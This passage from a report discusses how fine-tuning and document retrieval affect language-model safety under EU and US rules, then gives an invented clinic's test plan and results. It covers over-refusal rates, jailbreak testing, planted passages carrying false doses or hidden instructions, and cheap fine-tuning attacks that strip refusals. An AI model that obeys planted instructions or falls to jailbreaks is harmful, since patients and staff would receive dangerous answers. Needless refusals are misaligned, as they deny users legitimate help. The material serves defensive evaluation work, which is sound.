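An and colleagues' results with safe passages show that removing dangerous passages from the search results would not stop most harmful answers either, but it may still reduce over-refusal. *Steering Over-refusals Towards Safety in Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2025) gave models legitimate questions on subjects such as medicine, finance and law, with a mix of harmless and harmful passages. One harmful passage among three roughly doubled Llama-3-8B's over-refusal rate, and more harmful passages raised it further. A Qwen model rarely refused, so the benefit of filtering depends on the model.

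This kind of filtering is difficult in professional collections. A filter that removes descriptions of money laundering would also remove the manual a bank's investigators need. The bank could instead restrict access to such documents to the staff who work with them, as it would with private records.

Safety training could also include retrieved passages in the prompt, as the model will see them in use. Zhan and colleagues tried a version of this with search agents, rewarding safe and useful answers and penalising harmful search queries during training. They report much less harmful output, with about the same accuracy as training for accuracy alone. This training takes more expertise and computing power than adding a filter. A hospital or bank would also need harmful and harmless questions from its own field, paired with the passages its search program would return.

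## What regulators require, and a test that would answer them

Few of the rules that govern medicine, banking and law mention refusals. They mostly ask whether a finished product is fit for its stated purpose and who answers for it if it isn't. A deployer needs to know whether it can rely on the starting model's safety tests, and whether connecting a document search counts as a change that needs new evidence. These are the short answers for four sets of rules as of December 2026:

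| Rules | Is evidence about the starting model enough? | Does adding retrieval count as a change? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | No, the provider must test the whole system | It can, if the original assessment didn't plan for it |
| US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), device software | No, the FDA reviews the device for its intended use | Yes, but only some changes need a new submission |
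| US bank supervisors | No specific rule for generative AI; general principles suggest not | No specific rule; by analogy, yes |
| US lawyers' professional duties | No, the lawyer answers for the work itself | There is no formal test, but the lawyer has to understand the tool as it now works |

### When an adapter becomes a provider under the EU AI Act

The AI Act treats models and systems separately. Mistral-7B is a general-purpose model, while an assistant that combines it with a prompt, document search and an interface for nurses is a system.

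Very few deployers will become providers of a *model*. The European Commission, in its *General FAQ*, explains that this happens only if the fine-tuning uses more than a third of the computation that trained the original. If the deployer can't find or estimate that figure, the law firm Freshfields explains in *EU AI Act unpacked 27*, the threshold is a third of 10²³ operations for most general-purpose models. A common estimate of training computation is 6 × parameters × tokens. If ABN AMRO's examples average 200 tokens, its 30 passes over 1,600 examples took about

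6 × (7 × 10⁹) × (1,600 × 30 × 200) ≈ 4 × 10¹⁷ operations

The fallback threshold is roughly 80,000 times higher.

However, the amount of computation used in fine-tuning is a poor guide to how many refusals a model loses. In Guo and colleagues' experiment, fine-tuning on a hundred everyday examples undid most of a Llama model's refusals, and Stanford HAI describes an attack on GPT-3.5 Turbo that needed ten harmful examples and less than $0.20. Hacker and Holweg, in *The regulation of fine-tuning*, propose combining the compute threshold with a review of the risks a change introduces or amplifies, but this is not the law.

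The rules for high-risk *systems* matter more to regulated users. They cover listed uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, and products that need an outside assessment under EU safety law, including much medical software. A law firm's research tool or an internal assistant like ABN AMRO's would not usually count as high-risk.

The current text of the rule, on the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25* page, lists three ways in which another organisation becomes the provider of a high-risk system:

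- It puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market.
- It substantially modifies such a system, and the system remains high-risk.
- It changes the purpose of a system that was not high-risk, so that the system becomes high-risk.

The third can apply without any training. Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, gives the example of a company that uses a general chatbot and a prompt template to rank job applicants. The company becomes a provider because it changed the chatbot's purpose, even though it didn't modify the model. By the same reasoning, a clinic could become a provider by connecting a general chatbot to its treatment protocols and offering it for diagnosis. Fine-tuning the chatbot to write the clinic's newsletter would not have that effect.

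The boundary is less clear when staff start using a general assistant for sensitive work. Schnurr discusses HR employees who ask such an assistant to compare candidates but still rank them by hand, and concludes that the law doesn't settle whether their employer has become a provider.

### What counts as a substantial modification

A change to a high-risk system is a substantial modification if it was not foreseen or planned in the first conformity assessment (the check that the system meets the legal requirements) and it either affects compliance with those requirements or alters the intended purpose. The modified system then needs a new assessment. Schnurr's list of changes that may alter a system's risks includes fine-tuning on different data, adding data sources, revising the system prompt and reconfiguring filters. Adding retrieval may therefore be a substantial modification even though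 it leaves the model's weights unchanged.

Hacker and Holweg rank retrieval as a lighter form of customisation than fine-tuning. This ranking reasonably describes the engineering, but it would be a poor guide to how much testing a system needs. In An and colleagues' experiment, documents alone changed Llama-3-8B's safety more than fine-tuning changed safety in many of the fine-tuning experiments.

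A provider can describe future changes, such as monthly guideline updates, in the first assessment to avoid a new assessment for each one. A broader plan requires more testing at the start. Changes outside a system can also affect it. In another of Schnurr's examples, a vendor improves a hospital's surgical risk score under an approved plan, and a separate, unchanged alarm system that relies on the score then works less well. Updating the embedding model behind a document search could cause a similar problem, because the assistant would receive different passages.

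The Commission's AI Office is preparing guidelines on when an update counts as a substantial modification. The list of Commission drafts kept by Latvia's central bank, *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*, includes one on classifying high-risk systems and one on reporting serious incidents, but none on substantial modification. For now, each provider has to make and justify its own judgement.

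### What the provider has to show, and by when

*Article 9* requires providers to test a high-risk system before release "against prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit its purpose. They must also consider foreseeable misuse, which is the closest these duties come to testing whether a model complies with harmful requests. *Article 15* requires providers to declare the system's level of accuracy and protect it against data poisoning and breaches of confidentiality.

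The starting model's test results can support this work but can't replace it. When a deployer turns someone else's system into a high-risk one, the original provider has to give the deployer technical documentation, known failure modes and, where relevant, access for testing. The provider can avoid this duty by clearly stating that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one, so a clinic should check the provider's terms before it builds anything.

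Hacker and Holweg recommend that the developer test the base model on standard benchmarks and that the customiser test the adapted model in its actual setting. They also suggest keeping a copy of the base model, so that anyone investigating a harmful answer can check whether the base model gives it too. The result of that check may affect who pays compensation. They argue that a company that substantially modifies a model becomes its manufacturer under the EU's new product liability rules, which cover products marketed after 9 December 2026.

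The high-risk duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) set their start at 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for regulated products such as medical devices. Systems already on the market by then are exempt until their design changes significantly, but those meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. If a private clinic launches a medical assistant in 2027 and fine-tunes it again in 2029, the second round of training could therefore bring the whole product under the Act. The dates and duties for medical devices may also change again, since a European Commission proposal (2025) would revise medical-device law and the AI Act's list of product laws.

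The same regulation does mention refusal training, as one possible safeguard in connection with its bans on AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. Those bans have applied since 2 December 2026. EU law can therefore treat trained refusals as a safety measure, but the bans have little direct relevance to a text assistant in a clinic.

### Medical software in the United States

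The FDA regulates software as a medical device if its maker intends it for diagnosis or treatment. Since 2016, federal law has excluded some software that supports clinical decisions from that category. To qualify, the software must not analyse medical images or signals. It must also work with medical information, make its recommendations to a health professional, and let that professional independently review the basis for them. A chatbot that gives patients treatment advice doesn't qualify. In January 2026 the FDA revised its *Clinical Decision Support Software* guidance and relaxed its approach to software that offers a single recommendation when only one is clinically appropriate.

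Retrieval can help a product qualify by showing the professional the passages behind an answer. But this is useful only if the passages support the answer, and Kim and colleagues found that they often don't.

Once the FDA has cleared a device, its maker generally needs a new submission for a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, or for a major change in intended use. This rule applies whether the maker changes the model's weights or the documents it retrieves. The maker can ask the FDA to approve a *predetermined change control plan* in advance, which describes the changes, explains how the maker will develop and test them, and assesses their risks. Regular guideline updates might fit such a plan. Adding children's doses to a product cleared for adults probably would not, because it changes who the product is for.

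The FDA always reviews the device, so a developer's refusal scores for the starting model are at most background evidence. These duties fall mainly on companies that supply software to others. It is less settled how far they apply to a clinic that adapts a model only for its own patients.

### US banks and lawyers

On 17 April 2026 three US bank regulators replaced SR 11-7, the model-risk guidance that banks had used since 2011. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) excludes generative AI as too new and fast-changing. It is also explicitly unenforceable, and the regulators expect it to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

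The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell points out that banks' use of generative AI still falls under the general expectations for risk management, and supervisors can act against unsafe or unsound practices. The regulators also plan to ask for information about this use.

A bank could still sensibly borrow from the guidance. When a bank customises a vendor's model, sound practice is to document and justify the changes and evaluate them during validation. Using a model beyond its original purpose also calls for further analysis. For a language model, these principles would cover both fine-tuning and adding documents for retrieval, and the vendor's own tests would not be enough.

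For lawyers, the main US reference is the American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512 (2024), which applies the association's model rules of conduct to generative AI. It is advisory, and each state sets its own rules. Under the opinion, lawyers need a reasonable understanding of what the particular tool can and can't do, but they don't have to become AI experts. They must also check the tool's output, more or less closely depending on the tool and the task. Good experience with a tool can justify lighter checking, so a firm that changes the model or the document collection has less reason to rely on its earlier experience.

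Client confidentiality makes fine-tuning harder to justify than retrieval. Under the opinion, a lawyer needs a client's informed consent before putting the client's information into a tool that learns from it, and a standard clause in the engagement letter is not enough. A retrieval system can use access rules to keep clients' files separate, as it can with patients' records. The conduct rules also forbid a lawyer to help a client commit a crime or fraud, whether or not the firm's AI assistant would draft the letter.

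The origin of the starting model may also become a legal problem. According to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026), the Republican chairs of two House committees recommended in November that the government bar Chinese open-weight models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. The recommendation is not law. Fine-tuning doesn't change a model's origin, so if it became law, a hospital with federal contracts might have to replace a model such as II-Medical, which is built on Alibaba's Qwen3, and then repeat all its tests.

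### A test for a fictional clinic

Suppose a clinic called Lindenau wants an assistant to answer nurses' and patients' questions about medicines. The clinic starts with a weakly safety-tuned open-weight model, fine-tunes it on 4,000 questions with answers checked by its pharmacists, and connects it to the clinic's guidelines and leaflets. Lindenau and its results below are invented.

The clinic tests the starting model and the fine-tuned model in the same conditions:

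- with retrieval off;
- with unrelated passages, such as parking information;
- with whatever the search finds in the clinic's own collection;
- with a passage that contains the answer to a harmful request, such as a toxicology page on fatal doses;
- with a planted passage that gives a false dose or contains a hidden instruction.

It uses the system prompt and settings that the live assistant will have. Because identical training runs can produce different safety scores, it trains the fine-tuned model three times with different seeds. Before testing, it designates run 1 as the release candidate so that it can't pick the run that happens to score best.

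There are four sets of prompts:

| Prompts | Number | What counts as a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests, such as how to forge an opioid prescription | 600 | The answer gives real help |
| Jailbreak attempts, some over several turns | 600 | The answer gives real help |
| Legitimate questions, 200 of which sound alarming | 600 | Dangerous advice or, counted separately, a needless refusal |
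| Privacy probes | 600 | The answer reveals something the user may not see |

For the privacy probes, the clinic adds invented patients to its records so it can count leaks without exposing real patients. The planted passages are mainly for the legitimate questions and privacy probes.

### How many prompts are enough

If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in 600 independent prompts is (1 − *p*)⁶⁰⁰. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a perfect score:

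*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/600) ≈ 0.5%

A perfect result therefore still allows for about one failure in 200 harmful requests. With only 50 prompts, it would allow for almost 6%.

To compare two versions, the clinic needs enough prompts to tell a real change from chance. For failure rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, the usual approximation for the number of prompts per version is

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

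The 1.96 sets a 5% risk of a false alarm, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. For a rise from 2% to 5%,

*n* ≈ 7.85 × (0.0196 + 0.0475) / 0.0009 ≈ 585

Detecting a rise from 2% to 3% would take about 3,800 prompts per version, so Lindenau can't expect to notice changes that small. Giving both versions the same prompts usually helps, because the clinic can then look only at the prompts where the two versions' results differ.

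The prompts also have to be independent. If Lindenau writes 120 requests and rewords each one five times, it has 600 prompts but much less information. If the results for rewordings of a request have a correlation of 0.5, the set is worth about

600 / (1 + 4 × 0.5) = 200 independent prompts

and a perfect score would allow for a true rate of about 1.5%.

### Who decides whether an answer is harmful

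Two safety judges from different developers label every answer, because judges often disagree. The judges see only the question and the answer, since retrieved passages can mislead them. Two clinicians then read every answer that either judge flags, plus a random sample of the rest.

For the final version, the clinicians read all 600 answers to the harmful requests. If they read only 150 unflagged answers and found no harm, up to 2% of the unflagged answers could still be harmful, which is about a dozen in a set of 600. At 30 seconds per answer, reading all 600 takes each clinician five hours, which is a modest amount of work for a medical product.

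Pharmacists mark the legitimate answers against reference answers that they wrote before the test. They count dangerous errors separately from minor ones.

### The decision rule

Lindenau sets its limits before seeing any results. For each limit, the last column gives the highest true failure rate compatible with a pass, at 95% confidence.

| Measure | Most failures allowed | Upper bound on true rate |
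|---|---|---|
| Help with harmful requests | 6 of 600 | 2.0% |
| Successful jailbreaks | 20 of 600 | 4.8% |
| Dangerous advice | 1 of 600 | 0.8% |
| Needless refusals of alarming questions | 10 of 200 | 8.4% |
| Privacy leaks | 0 of 600 | 0.5% |

If the system meets every limit, the clinic releases it to patients and staff. If it misses only the jailbreak limit, the clinic releases it only to signed-in staff, because the clinic can log their use. If it misses any other limit, the clinic doesn't release it. Because fine-tuning carries risks, Lindenau will keep it only if it raises accuracy by at least five percentage points with retrieval on.

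Setting the limits requires a judgement about how much harm is acceptable. The limits are absolute because a comparison with a weak starting model is too easy to pass. If the unsafe-response rate fell from 22% to 15%, the model would be safer, but the clinic still couldn't use it.

### Invented results and what the clinic does with them

These are the invented unsafe-response rates for the 600 harmful requests:

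| Documents supplied | Starting model | Fine-tuned, run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 18% | 16% | 23% |
| Unrelated passages | 3% | 4% | 3% | 5% |
| Clinic's own collection | 25% | 28% | 26% | 30% |
| Passage with the answer | 55% | 58% | 54% | 61% |

With the clinic's own documents, which is how people will use the assistant, the three fine-tuned runs average 28%, compared with 25% for the starting model. Without documents, they average 19%, compared with 22%, although run 3 is slightly worse than the starting model. If Lindenau had tested only without documents, it might have concluded that fine-tuning made the model safer. Retrieval adds 3 points to the starting model's rate and 9 to the fine-tuned average, so separate tests of fine-tuning and retrieval would have missed their combined effect.

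Retrieval raises the starting model's accuracy on the legitimate questions from 62% to 85%. The fine-tuned model scores 87% with retrieval, only 2 points more, and that difference could easily be chance. The clinic drops the fine-tuned model under its own rule.

With retrieval, the starting model still gives 150 harmful answers, far above the limit of 6. Both models also repeat the planted false dose more than half the time. Lindenau replaces the starting model with one that has stronger refusals, adds a filter built on its own examples, and makes the search check each user's access rights. It also corrects two outdated leaflets and limits who can add documents. It then tests the new system with the clinic's collection, using fresh prompts because it used the old ones to guide the repairs.

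| Measure | First system, without fine-tuning | New system | New system within limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help with harmful requests | 150 of 600 | 4 of 600 | Yes |
| Successful jailbreaks | 288 of 600 | 27 of 600 | No |
| Dangerous advice | 5 of 600 | 1 of 600 | Yes |
| Needless refusals of alarming questions | 3 of 200 | 9 of 200 | Yes |
| Privacy leaks | 9 of 600 | 0 of 600 | Yes |

The judges had flagged three of the four harmful answers, and the clinicians found the fourth by reading the whole set. Lindenau changed several things at once, so it can't tell which change helped most, but the release decision depends only on whether the whole system passes.

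The assistant failed the jailbreak test because 27 of 600 attempts succeeded, and the clinic had agreed to allow no more than 20. This result is the hardest to accept because the observed rate of 4.5% sounds close enough, but the true rate could be as high as about 6%. The clinic releases the assistant to signed-in staff and withholds it from patients until a later version passes.

Lindenau also decides in advance which tests to repeat after each kind of change. New guidelines require repeating all four sets of prompts with retrieval on, because even harmless documents can change whether a model refuses. A new model or another round of fine-tuning requires repeating the whole test. According to Schnurr, EU product guidance does not require retesting aspects that a change doesn't affect, so correcting a telephone number in a leaflet shouldn't require running the 2,400 prompts again.
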